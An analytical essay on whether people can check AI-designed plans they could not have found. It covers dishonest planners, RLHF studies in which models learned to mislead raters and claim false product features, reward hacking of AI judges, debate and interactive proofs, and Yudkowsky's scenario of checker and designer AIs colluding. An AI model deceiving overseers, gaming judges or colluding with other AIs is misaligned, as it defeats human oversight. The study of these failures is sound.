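Suppose the town with the 250 rules hires a consultant to design its bus network, and he secretly owns land on the edge of town. He is no cleverer than the clerk who checks his work, but he can search the networks that obey every rule for one that raises the value of his land and leaves a poor district with a bus every two hours. The clerk will find nothing wrong with it. An honest consultant might also propose a network with a fault that the rules don't cover, but only by accident.

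People can check fewer plans when the planner is seeking approval for something other than what people want, which partly supports the claim. In the discussion of Christiano's examples, one reader pointed out that when someone is trying hard to lie to you, checking their claims can be harder than finding the truth without them. If so, anyone who could check the plan could also have found it, as premise 1 requires. The textbook from the future also becomes a weaker counterexample, since its readers trust it only because they know where it came from.

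Other counterexamples still hold. Whether a roster follows the rules doesn't depend on the planner's motives, and Lean's kernel checks a dishonest planner's proof the same way as any other. Yudkowsky allows in item 36 that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at something as simple as tic-tac-toe. His comparison is much more convincing for plans that people have to judge by reading them and predicting what would happen.

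### How much an approval is worth

Suppose 1 plan in 1,000 is good, and a checker accepts 95 percent of the good plans and 1 percent of the bad ones. Out of 100,000 plans, she accepts 95 of the 100 good ones and 999 of the 99,900 bad ones, so about 9 percent of the plans she accepts are good. If the planner shapes its bad plans so that half of them pass, she accepts the same 95 good plans and 49,950 bad ones, and the share of accepted plans that are good falls to about 0.2 percent.

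| Share of bad plans that pass | Good plans accepted | Bad plans accepted | Accepted plans that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 10 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 2 | 95 | 49,950 | 0.2% |

Let a be the share of good plans that pass and b the share of bad plans that pass (the false acceptance rate). An approval multiplies the odds that a plan is good by a/b. This factor is 0.95/0.01 = 95 with the honest planner but only 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 with the dishonest one. The checker recognises good plans as well as before, but her approval is now only weak evidence that a plan is good.

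A dishonest planner can also decide how many of its proposals are good. If it never offers a good one, every plan that passes is bad, however careful the checker is.

### Choosing the most convincing version

The rate of false acceptance can rise just as much without any intent to deceive. Suppose an AI makes 69 honest attempts to explain each idea, and the company using it shows the checker only the most convincing one. If each write-up of a bad idea has an independent 1 percent chance of passing, and the company can predict which ones will pass, the chance that a bad idea passes is 1 − 0.99⁶⁹, or about 50 percent. Good ideas nearly always pass, but they are so rare that only about 0.2 percent of the accepted ideas are good.

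Choosing among different ideas can work well if the judge can tell which are better. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example in which the best of four answers is worth 0.90, but a judge who gives all four the same top score gets 0.74 on average. AI judges in *Time to REFLECT* (2026) were less accurate when they picked the one sound piece of work from a group with four to seven flawed alternatives than when they compared it with one alternative at a time. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because a judge who is right about 90 percent of pairs would pick the best of eight only 48 percent of the time if the mistakes were independent.

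Training can have the same effect as picking the most convincing version. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to get high predicted ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this training alongside the simpler method of generating several answers and returning the one with the highest predicted rating. In item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky warns that raters' mistakes are regular and predictable, so a system that learns to please raters will also learn to exploit their mistakes.

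### Wrong answers that people accept

People sometimes accept wrong answers for years even when nobody is trying to fool them. Kempe's flawed proof of the four colour theorem was accepted for eleven years. He considered a map in which every region but one has a colour, and the last region's neighbours include all four colours. To free a colour for that region, he took a chain of regions that alternate between two colours, such as red and yellow, and swapped the colours along it. In the hardest case he made two swaps. Each swap works by itself, but if certain chains cross, making both can leave two neighbouring regions red.

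In 1890, Percy Heawood found the mistake in Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem. A map of only 15 regions is enough to show it, so others could confirm the mistake quickly once someone had drawn the map. Kempe had not meant to mislead anyone, and the theorem was true. Someone who wanted a false proof to pass would have looked for a mistake like this.

Modern AI models can also be convincing without intending to deceive. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students judged several models' answers to questions about digital circuits. On seven questions that every model got wrong, students judged a wrong answer correct 68 percent of the time. The paper attributes this to how plausible the explanations sounded. But the students had been asked which model was right, which may have encouraged them to pick one.

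Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training models for human approval makes their wrong answers more convincing. They gave 35 people three minutes each to judge answers to questions about long texts, and ten students ten minutes each to judge computer programs, and paid them more for correct judgments. After the training, people accepted more of the models' answers, but the answers were hardly more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 30 to 48 percent for programs. For questions about texts, it rose from 41 to 65 percent or from 47 to 70 percent, depending on how answers were scored during training.

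Much of this may have been due to flaws in the experiment. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training had cut the texts so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The model that scored the answers was not given the texts. When they gave both models the full texts and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They repeated only one of the three experiments, and without the human judges. They also accept that training for approval can create an incentive to mislead people.

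Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the texts from the scoring model to imitate people who have no time to read a long document. Both sides may be right. Training for approval can make a model more accurate if the judge has enough information to recognise a correct answer and the model has enough to find one. If both lack that information, the model can gain approval only by being convincing. People judging a plan to end the danger from AI would probably be closer to the second situation, because much of what determines whether the plan works would be unknown to them.

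Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied AI shopping assistants that knew more than their customers, who wanted a product with a certain feature. When one assistant knew that a product lacked the feature, it told customers the product had it in 12 percent of cases before being trained for customer satisfaction and 68 percent afterward. When it had no information either way, the figure rose from 21 to 85 percent. Tests of what the models internally treated as true suggested that they had become less committed to reporting the facts, more than confused about them.

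When a product had the feature, the assistant said so 87.5 percent of the time before the training and 97.8 percent afterwards. Before the training, it also claimed the feature 11.8 percent of the time when it knew the product lacked it. Its claim therefore multiplied the odds that the product had the feature, compared with the assistant knowing it didn't, by 87.5/11.8, or about 7.4. After the training, the claim multiplied those odds by only about 1.4. The models were small and old, though, and the experiment measured what they told customers, not whether real customers believed them.

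The most recent of these experiments used an AI judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one of Google's Gemini models on mathematics problems, with the approval of a weaker Gemini model as its reward. They held back the correct answers to measure accuracy. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell while approval kept rising, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The problem appeared even sooner when the judge chose between two solutions. Adding an AI critic to argue against each solution largely prevented the decline, at least on these problems.

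In the same study, Kenton and colleagues told the model to give wrong answers and then trained it for approval. It learned to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy recovered to about the usual peak. Solving the problems seems to have been easier than winning approval for wrong answers. Christiano had made a similar argument about computer chips. He argued that someone who tries their hardest to make a chip that people will consider useful will typically make a useful one, and that making a useless chip that seems useful is much harder. This is reassuring about a planner that only wants approval, but one that wants, say, to melt the world's GPUs for its own reasons gains nothing from offering people a plan that is merely good for them.

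### Months of work by many critics

If the stakes were high enough, a false plan might have to get past hundreds of people rather than one tired judge. They could study it for months, and any of them who found a serious flaw could stop it.

Suppose twenty critics each miss half of the dishonest planner's bad plans, and people accept a plan only if all twenty approve. If the critics' mistakes are independent, about one in a million bad plans will pass. The critics will also reject about 64 percent of good plans, since each rejects 5 percent, but 99.7 percent of the plans they accept will be good. Critics can also share a mistake, as mathematicians did when they missed the error in Kempe's proof of the four color theorem. If 1 percent of the bad plans depend on a mistake that all twenty critics make, at most about 9 percent of the accepted plans will be good, and adding more critics won't help.

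Critics have a large advantage because people can often confirm a flaw in a plan quickly once someone has found it. Christiano looked at some results of the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly does something malicious. He thought laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once shown it. He asked for examples of flaws that are hard to confirm even after someone has pointed them out, and said he had not seen any.

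Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common. He also mentioned juries, which are notoriously unreliable even though each side's lawyer tries to point out the other's mistakes. Christiano answered that people could look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred, and see whether any exist. That seems a fair test. Juries are weaker evidence than Wentworth suggests, because jurors may misunderstand the law or decide to ignore it.

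But somebody still has to find the flaw, and Christiano accepts that an attacker can put all their effort into hiding it while a defender has to search everywhere. Another reader objected that finding and fixing one problem after another doesn't tell you when none are left.

Christiano thinks a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough for people to delegate work to AI. That is plausible for a planner that makes many small proposals. If critics have a 50 percent chance of catching each dishonest proposal, the planner has only about a 0.1 percent chance of getting ten accepted, and people can stop using it after the first one they catch. The argument is less plausible for an irreversible plan, because the planner may need to deceive the critics only once.

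### Kinds of plan that are hard to fake

People could decide in advance to consider only kinds of plan that are hard to fake, as a reader suggested to Soares. Machine-checked proofs are the hardest to fake, but other kinds of plan can be hard to fake too. For example, the town could refuse any network that changes more than five of its 60 existing decisions. That leaves about 6 million networks instead of more than 10¹⁸, so the consultant has far fewer networks in which to hide a scheme, and five changes can do only limited damage.

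Such a restriction also rejects many good plans. Suppose it accepts 5 percent of good proposals and one in a million bad ones. If 1 proposal in 1,000 is good, about 98 percent of the accepted plans are good, but finding a good plan that passes takes 20,000 checks on average. A computer may do that in an afternoon, but an expert who needs a week for each check would take almost 400 years.

It is also unclear whether any kind of plan that is hard to fake would be powerful enough to end the danger. Plans made only of familiar steps are easier to judge, but people are also more likely to think of them unaided, so a strict enough restriction to such plans could make premise 1 nearly true. The premise still wouldn't be entirely true, because familiar steps can combine in ways nobody has thought of, as the bus decisions do.

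### Questions with only one acceptable answer

A planner has less opportunity to cheat if it can't choose between acceptable answers. Suppose a million bus networks obey all the rules, and 1 percent of them have a serious fault that no rule covers. A dishonest planner can propose a faulty one every time. If the town asks for the first acceptable network in a fixed order, only one answer is correct. Unless faulty networks happen to come early in the order, that network has about a 1 percent chance of being faulty.

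*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* describes how people could get such an answer from a system they don't trust. The town can write each network as 60 binary digits and ask whether any acceptable network begins with 0. If one does, the first digit is 0, and if not, it is 1. The town then asks the same question about the second digit, and so on. After 60 questions, the town knows the whole network without having let the planner choose it.

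A "yes" is easy to check. The planner can give a computer one network that fits, and the computer checks it and then deletes it so that nobody sees it. A "no" is harder to check, because nobody knows a short certificate for it in general. The essay proposes interactive proofs, in which a checker asks an untrusted prover a series of partly random questions.

Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a man claims that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, secretly decides at random whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. He can always tell if the balls are different colours, but if they are the same he can only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. She can therefore become almost certain of a difference she cannot see, even if she assumes that he is a liar.

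Computer scientists have proved that interactive proofs work for every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, including whether no acceptable network begins with 0. It is less clear how much work the prover would have to do. People would still need an exact specification, which nobody has for a pivotal act.

The planner can also refuse to answer, and people can't tell whether it is unable or unwilling. By answering only some questions, it might steer people towards the plan it wants. The essay calls this a "potentially fatal obstacle" and suggests that people could decide beforehand which questions to ask after each possible response, or stop using a planner they suspect of holding back. Deciding beforehand is safer, but people may not know enough to write a list of questions that leads to a pivotal act.

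### Relying on the planner's honesty

The reader who proposed the hard-to-fake kinds of plan also noted that, for some kinds, people would wrongly feel sure they could tell a good plan from a bad one. They would then need another reason to think the planner wasn't deceiving them. But if they relied on that reason, the check would no longer be protecting them.

This is largely right about plans that people judge by reading them. Suppose the checker accepts 1 percent of an honest planner's bad plans. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the planner is dishonest and can get half of its bad plans past her, she should expect to accept 5.9 percent of bad plans, and the chance that a plan she approves is good falls from about 9 percent to 1.6 percent. Her check still catches many honest mistakes, but the value of her approval depends heavily on whether she can trust the planner.

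It is hard for someone checking a plan to find out whether the AI that wrote it is honest. In item 31 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky points out that an AI that understands its situation can choose what people see of its behaviour, so good behaviour in tests doesn't prove that it is honest. The checker would need evidence from how the AI was trained or how it works inside.

The objection doesn't apply to checks that work equally well whatever the planner is trying to do, such as running a proof through Lean's kernel. For other kinds of plan, people could estimate the rate of false acceptance by having skilled people write deliberately bad plans and counting how many pass. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 bad plans pass, they would need to test about 30,000 and have none pass. Even then, the result would apply only to planners no better at deception than the people who wrote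 the bad plans.

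## Whether AI assistance extends what people can check

People who can't check a plan by themselves might be able to with help from other AI systems. The claim overlooks this because it treats people's ability to check plans as fixed. Research on "scalable oversight", or how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, offers three main ideas for extending that ability. An AI critic can point out possible flaws, an AI can split a large question into smaller ones, or two AIs can argue while a person judges.

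### A critic that points to the flaw

Suppose an AI writes the software for a town's bus timetable, and the software uses the wrong day's timetable for any bus still running at midnight. A reviewer could read the code for a week without noticing. If a second AI suggests testing a bus that leaves at 23:55, she can see the mistake in a minute.

In his 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, alignment researcher Jan Leike uses code review as his main example. Like Christiano, he argues that checking an answer is easier than finding one in many fields, including alignment research. He concedes that there are exceptions. For instance, writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given scribble is yours.

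Leike sorts tasks into levels. People can judge level-one tasks without help. They need an assistant to judge level-two tasks, but developers can train that assistant entirely on level-one tasks. Reporting a bug is often level one, because people can confirm the bug, while judging a whole program is level two. Assistants trained at level two could then help with level three, and so on. Leike thinks that if level two worked, people could obtain alignment research free of any flaw they would recognise once someone pointed it out.

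An AI critic could greatly extend what people can check, but this depends on the critic finding the flaws. When it finds nothing, people have to rely on its skill and honesty.

To measure how well people can check answers with and without AI assistance, Leike proposes planting subtle flaws in real answers. Each person sees either the original or the flawed version, chosen at random, and researchers count the flaws each person finds. In an early test on summaries, people found more flaws when they had AI-written critiques.

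### Splitting a question into parts

Nobody can tell at a glance whether a new bus network leaves any district worse off. But people can ask about each district separately, then about each district's journeys to the hospital, the schools and the shops. Splitting every question into ten, three times over, produces 1,000 small questions. People or AI systems answer these and combine the answers.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) compares this to a breadth-first search, which covers everything at one level before going deeper. Debate and critiques of critiques are depth-first and follow one disputed point to deeper levels, so a person might judge only one of the 1,000 questions.

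Splitting a question into parts for people to check fails if the important part is left out. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had the AI model GPT-5-mini break questions into about nine parts each and pass the parts it was unsure of to people. People's accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, fell by 42 points on graduate-level science questions, and didn't change on questions about whether someone was being deceptive. For a conversation about gardening, the model asked people to check the gardening advice, but not whether the AI giving it was behaving suspiciously. The test had only 122 questions from eight collections, so the individual figures are rough.

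### Random questions

The colour-blind woman with the two balls asked questions the man couldn't predict, so his chance of bluffing successfully halved each round. A similar interactive proof works for claims that have no known short certificate, such as the claim that none of the 2⁶⁰ possible bus networks obeys all the town's rules.

For example, suppose a town has two yes-or-no decisions to make about its network, x and y, each 1 for yes and 0 for no, and one rule, that at least one must be yes. The formula x + y − xy equals 1 if a network obeys the rule and 0 if it doesn't, so its sum over all four possible networks is the number of acceptable ones, which is three. A dishonest planner claims that there are four.

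1. The clerk asks for the total over both values of y, as a formula in x. The true answer is x + 1, which gives 1 when x is 0 and 2 when x is 1, or 3 altogether.
2. That would expose the planner, so it makes up a formula whose two values add up to 4, such as 2x + 1.
3. The clerk picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 5, and puts it in place of x. This makes no sense as a decision, but the arithmetic still works. The planner's formula gives 11. The clerk works out the true total herself and gets 6.

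Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the planner has at most a 1 in 100 chance of getting away with it.

With 60 decisions, the clerk can't work out the true total in step 3, because it covers 2⁵⁹ networks. Instead she makes the planner justify that total in the same way, replacing one more decision with a random number each round. After 60 rounds nothing remains to add up, and she puts her 60 numbers into the original formula once. She works with remainders after division by a large prime to keep the arithmetic manageable. The formulas are now curves that may cross up to 250 times, once for each rule, but if she chooses from at least 2⁶⁰ numbers, the chance of a successful lie is below one in 70 trillion.

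Methods like this give the general result about polynomial memory, IP = PSPACE (IP stands for interactive proofs). PSPACE includes everything in NP and probably far more. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* points out that the random questions are essential. If the planner could predict them, it could write out the whole exchange beforehand as an ordinary certificate, and the method would cover only NP.

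A checker can confirm answers that she could never have worked out herself. But she needs an exact specification, as she would for a machine-checked proof, and an honest planner has to add up an enormous number of terms.

### Two debaters and a judge

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, uses human judgement in place of the formula. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. One AI writes a large change to a program, and a second claims that a certain function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that relies on a library of existing code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to check which version the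 company runs.

A second debater can work out where the argument is weakest, so the judge doesn't have to. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, in theory, a judge needs to read only a small part of the transcript.

But the honest debater must also be able to find the weak point. For example, one debater, Alice, might claim that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test can convince her opponent, Bob, that she is wrong without revealing either factor. Alice then divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. One of these claims must be false, but to keep choosing the right range Bob would have to find a factor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. Alice may not know the factors either. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and such arguments also appeared in early experiments.

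Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules to deal with this. In prover-estimator debate, Alice splits her argument into parts and Bob estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part and claims that his estimate is too high or too low. If one of ten parts is false and neither knows which, Bob can give each a 10 percent chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true part, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and she gains little. If she does the same at the next level down, his error shrinks to about one point.

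They prove that an honest Alice can win if she knows the answers to all the parts of her argument and the argument is stable, meaning small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't greatly change the conclusion. They also prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, even if her argument is unstable, with effort comparable to hers. However, the bound on Bob's effort grows quickly with the number of parts in her argument. It includes a factor of 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

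The main theorem in an early version was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly. Three computer scientists, now co-authors, found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version came out in July 2026.

The same three worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that this protocol makes honesty the best policy on every question, not just on average. Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a subject support her, and names 66 that she says do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support her, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob has about a one in four chance of finding one of those with a single random pick, and about a 99 percent chance of finding at least one with 16 picks.

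If Alice claims only 50 of the 99, one bad paper overturns her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. So the protocol lets him object that her argument is too fragile, and she then loses even if she is right. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better without further assumptions about how human judgements relate to each other.

Many plans are fragile in this way. If a plan has 20 stages and fails when any of them fails, a random pick may have only a 1 in 20 chance of finding the bad stage. The guarantee then saves no work over checking every stage, although a Bob who could spot the weak stage would still be useful. Debate is better suited to claims with much overlapping evidence and to plans with backups.

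### What happened with real judges

Early experiments with debate had mixed results. In 2022, short debates didn't make people more accurate on questions about long texts. In 2023 and 2024, debate helped when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see. When judges had the same information as the debaters, they weren't consistently more accurate with debate than on their own.

The largest recent experiment with people, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), collected 507 judgments about little-known developments in science and technology. Each question had two possible answers, and about half of the judges began with a mistaken belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for a different answer in three turns of up to 100 words.

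| Human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, two AI debaters | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One judge, one AI adviser arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Several judges with weighted votes, two AI debaters | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate clearly did better than a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. But random guessing would score 50 percent, so much of the improvement came from correcting mistaken beliefs. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise from 51 to 58 percent could easily be due to chance.

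Debates helped AI judges less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop may have been due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain why AI critics help in some cases and not others. In the study, weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual puzzles, with and without a critic. In three of five pairs of models, the critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. It didn't help in the other two, where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked less once it had a critique to read, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no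 measurable difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but anyone choosing a critic could easily test for both problems first.

People also rely on AI assistance when it is wrong. Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions on which it was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28 to 38 percent, about what the model achieved alone. They improved by 17 percentage points on questions the model got right, but by only 5 points, which could be chance, on those it got wrong, where checking matters most. Xu and colleagues add that simply showing people an AI's output also often failed in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which tested nine kinds of help with fact-checking.

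Critics can also game the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment on mathematics problems, training with a critic raised peak accuracy by about two percentage points, nearly half as much as training with the correct answers did. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limiting the critic to 150 words or fewer fixed this but left less room for complicated objections.

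### When the planner is much more capable

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues estimated how well oversight works as the gap in ability grows. They had AI models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or see through an opponent, and measured ability with Elo, the rating system used in chess. In a game that favors neither side, a player rated 400 points higher should win about 91 percent of the time.

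Oversight happens in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so the risks of failure add up. The table gives estimates using the best number of stages.

| Game | The overseer's task | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hostile player in a group | 13.5% |
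| Backdoor code | Notice malicious code in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much the best, but a judge who guesses gets 50 percent. At wider gaps, success generally falls further.

Some results were more encouraging. More capable judges did better in debates, while more capable debaters were no better at winning them. More capable attackers were more likely to write malicious code that worked, but not code that was harder to spot. The models were all from early 2025 or before, and the estimates extend trends from simple games, so they are weak evidence about a planner designing a pivotal act. Still, the estimates suggest that assistance that works at a small capability gap won't necessarily work at a larger one.

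### Trusting the helpers

Using AI critics shifts some of the trust people must place in the planner onto the critics. Leike says that knowing when to trust an assistant is a core open problem. He worries that a system might recognise when a task is beyond its supervisors and exploit this.

The critics may share the planner's faults without intending any harm. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems with the same training data, or even the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten AI-written papers each give evidence that a new system is safe, and all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5 percent chance of being false. There is then a 5 percent chance that they all fail together, however carefully people check the rest of each paper.

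Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, doubt that splitting up the question would solve this. Someone would still have to decide how much to infer about a stronger model from an experiment on a weak one, and experts disagree about such judgments. Also, no existing method is good at combining uncertain answers whose errors are related.

The AIs that help people check a plan might also cooperate with the AI that wrote it. In item 35 of *AGI Ruin*, on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky imagines an AI with a hidden goal of making paperclips checking a design by an AI with a hidden goal of making staples. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves the design. Or it could hide a new superintelligence in the design, which only a superhuman checker would notice and which would divide the universe between them. The estimates by Engels and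 colleagues assume that debaters oppose each other.

Developers can reward a critic only for flaws that people confirm, but the critic may have goals other than earning that reward. Leike suggests planting flaws as a test, which would expose a critic that never reports any, but not one that can tell planted flaws from the planner's own and reports only the planted ones.

People could use critics too weak to make such a deal. Yudkowsky says human-level intelligences can't make the first kind, in which the checker has to verify the designer's commitment. But Elasky and colleagues found that a critic no better than the judge adds nothing. A useful critic of a pivotal plan must therefore be better than people at finding the plan's flaws, but unable or unwilling to cooperate with its designer. Nobody knows whether such critics can be good enough.

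Researchers could measure the judges' accuracy in these experiments only because they already knew the answers, but nobody has an answer key for a plan to end the danger from AI. A debate also can't bring out a fact that neither debater knows. In 1930, two excellent debaters could have argued for weeks about chlorofluorocarbons without mentioning the ozone layer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing assistants on finished research projects that are too recent for the models to have learned about, which would be closer to checking a new plan.

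### Whether this counts as people checking

When an AI critic points to a bug in a program and the reviewer confirms it, she has checked the bug herself, so it doesn't matter whether the critic is honest. But if she approves the program, her confidence depends partly on the critic having found nothing else. People can therefore use an AI's help to reject a plan without trusting the AI, but they have to trust it to some extent when they accept one.

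If checking a plan with AI help still counts as human checking, people can check more plans but can't find any more without AI, which makes premise 1 even less plausible. Yudkowsky could still defend item 30 by arguing that no AI critic good enough to judge a pivotal plan would be trustworthy.

If checking a plan with AI help doesn't count as human verification, a defender can keep the claim for people who work entirely without AI. But the claim then compares only what people can find alone with what they can check alone. In Drexler's design, AI advisers criticise the plans before people choose one. To apply the claim to that design, a defender has to show that the advisers can't be both capable enough and honest enough. No argument about the limits of human understanding can show that.

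## Speed, scale and cheap labour as a source of power

Premise 1 is that people can both find and carry out any plan they can check. The vaccination campaign is a counterexample, because a government may know exactly how to vaccinate 50 million people and still not have the 10,000 vaccinators it needs. People often know what to do and agree that it would work, but it takes more skilled hours than they have, or they need the result sooner than they could produce it.

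Suppose a government learns that one type of concrete weakens with age, and wants engineers to check the drawings of 50,000 schools for it. If each school takes 32 hours, the job takes 1.6 million hours, or about a year's work for 1,000 engineers. If only 200 engineers are available, it takes five years, and some roofs may not last that long. An AI that read all the drawings in a week would make the plan possible without adding to what engineers know about concrete.

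Mathematicians had a proof of Fermat's last theorem and a way to check a formal translation of it, but lacked the time to write the translation. Andrew Wiles published his proof in 1995, and about ten years later the computer scientist Jan Bergstra proposed translating it into a form computers could check. Kevin Buzzard started a community project to do so in 2024 and expected it to take years. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude finished a translation in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way.

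AI can provide hours of labour, and sometimes save money, but it can't give the consent that some plans need from other people. The treaty between the United States and China would still need both governments to agree, however many AI systems worked on the drafts.

### Christiano's alternative to a pivotal act

Christiano thinks AI could reduce the danger mostly by doing a large amount of useful work. In disagreement 5 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he says AI systems that share people's goals could shorten the dangerous period in three ways. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous other systems are, and use up the "free energy" that a hostile AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively.

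He uses "free energy" to mean easy opportunities that nobody has taken yet. A hostile AI might, for example, break into badly protected computers and run copies of itself on them. If other AI systems have already found and closed most of the security holes, the hostile AI will grow more slowly and people will have longer to notice it, even though no single repair would be a pivotal act.

In Disagreement 7, Christiano says he expects AI to help with alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, at first in small ways, by suggesting ideas, pointing out problems with them and proposing changes. He thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. He agrees with Yudkowsky that this doesn't make the problem go away, because if people can't solve alignment, it isn't obvious that AI systems will.

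He also thinks it is very unclear whether AI systems will know many things about the world that people don't, as Yudkowsky expects. They might understand about as much as people, or even less, but have other advantages, such as thinking much faster. People could then check a powerful AI's plans fairly easily, because the plans would contain few unfamiliar ideas.

In a 2021 dialogue with Yudkowsky, Richard Ngo proposed discussing a similar idea, the pivotal act of making progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that this would be more dangerous than having an AI design tiny machines, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, which is one of the kinds of work he worried about, and they have not caused a catastrophe. But he was talking about a system able to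 solve alignment for us, and today's systems may be far from that.

### The seL4 kernel and 123 libraries

Programmers have known for decades that they can rule out whole classes of bugs by proving that a program doesn't have them, but they rarely do it because it takes so long. The best-known example of a program verified this way is seL4, a small kernel, which is the central part of an operating system and controls what other programs can do. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At that rate, a system of 10 million lines would take about 23,000 person-years.

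In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents this as evidence that such proofs no longer require years of expert effort.

The project began with tests that people had already written. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs huge numbers of more or less random inputs and watches for crashes. However long such a test runs, it tries only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, since the number of different inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits. Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a statement that the program exits normally on every such input. Claude then wrote a proof, and the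 kernel of Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, confirmed it.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that work on the proofs took a few weeks and covered 239 test programs. They rule out crashes, failed internal checks and memory errors, in which a program reads or writes in the wrong part of memory. Attackers often use memory errors to take over a computer.

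The proofs leave out a good deal:

- They cover only the parts of each library that the tests call.
- In general they don't show that a library gives the right answer, only that it doesn't crash. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) mentions an exception, a proof that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows its published standard.
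- They assume that the program does one thing at a time and has a fixed amount of memory.
- They apply to programs compiled for RISC-V chips, and rely on a simplified model of how the chip and Linux behave. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 chips.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what the two security companies believe is the first published proof covering everything a complete x86 program does under Linux. They used AI models guided by human experts.

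The seL4 proof is also much stronger, since it shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, so it would be wrong to credit Claude with 2,460 person-years of work (20 times 123). Still, specialists knew how to prove the weaker properties for these libraries and nobody had done so, probably mainly because of the cost.

Premise 1 is false whether writing a proof counts as carrying out a plan or, as a defender of the claim could object, as finding one. If the plan is "prove that these libraries don't crash", people already had it but lacked the time to carry it out. If each proof is itself a plan, people could check proofs that they would not have found in time.

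### The share that people must do

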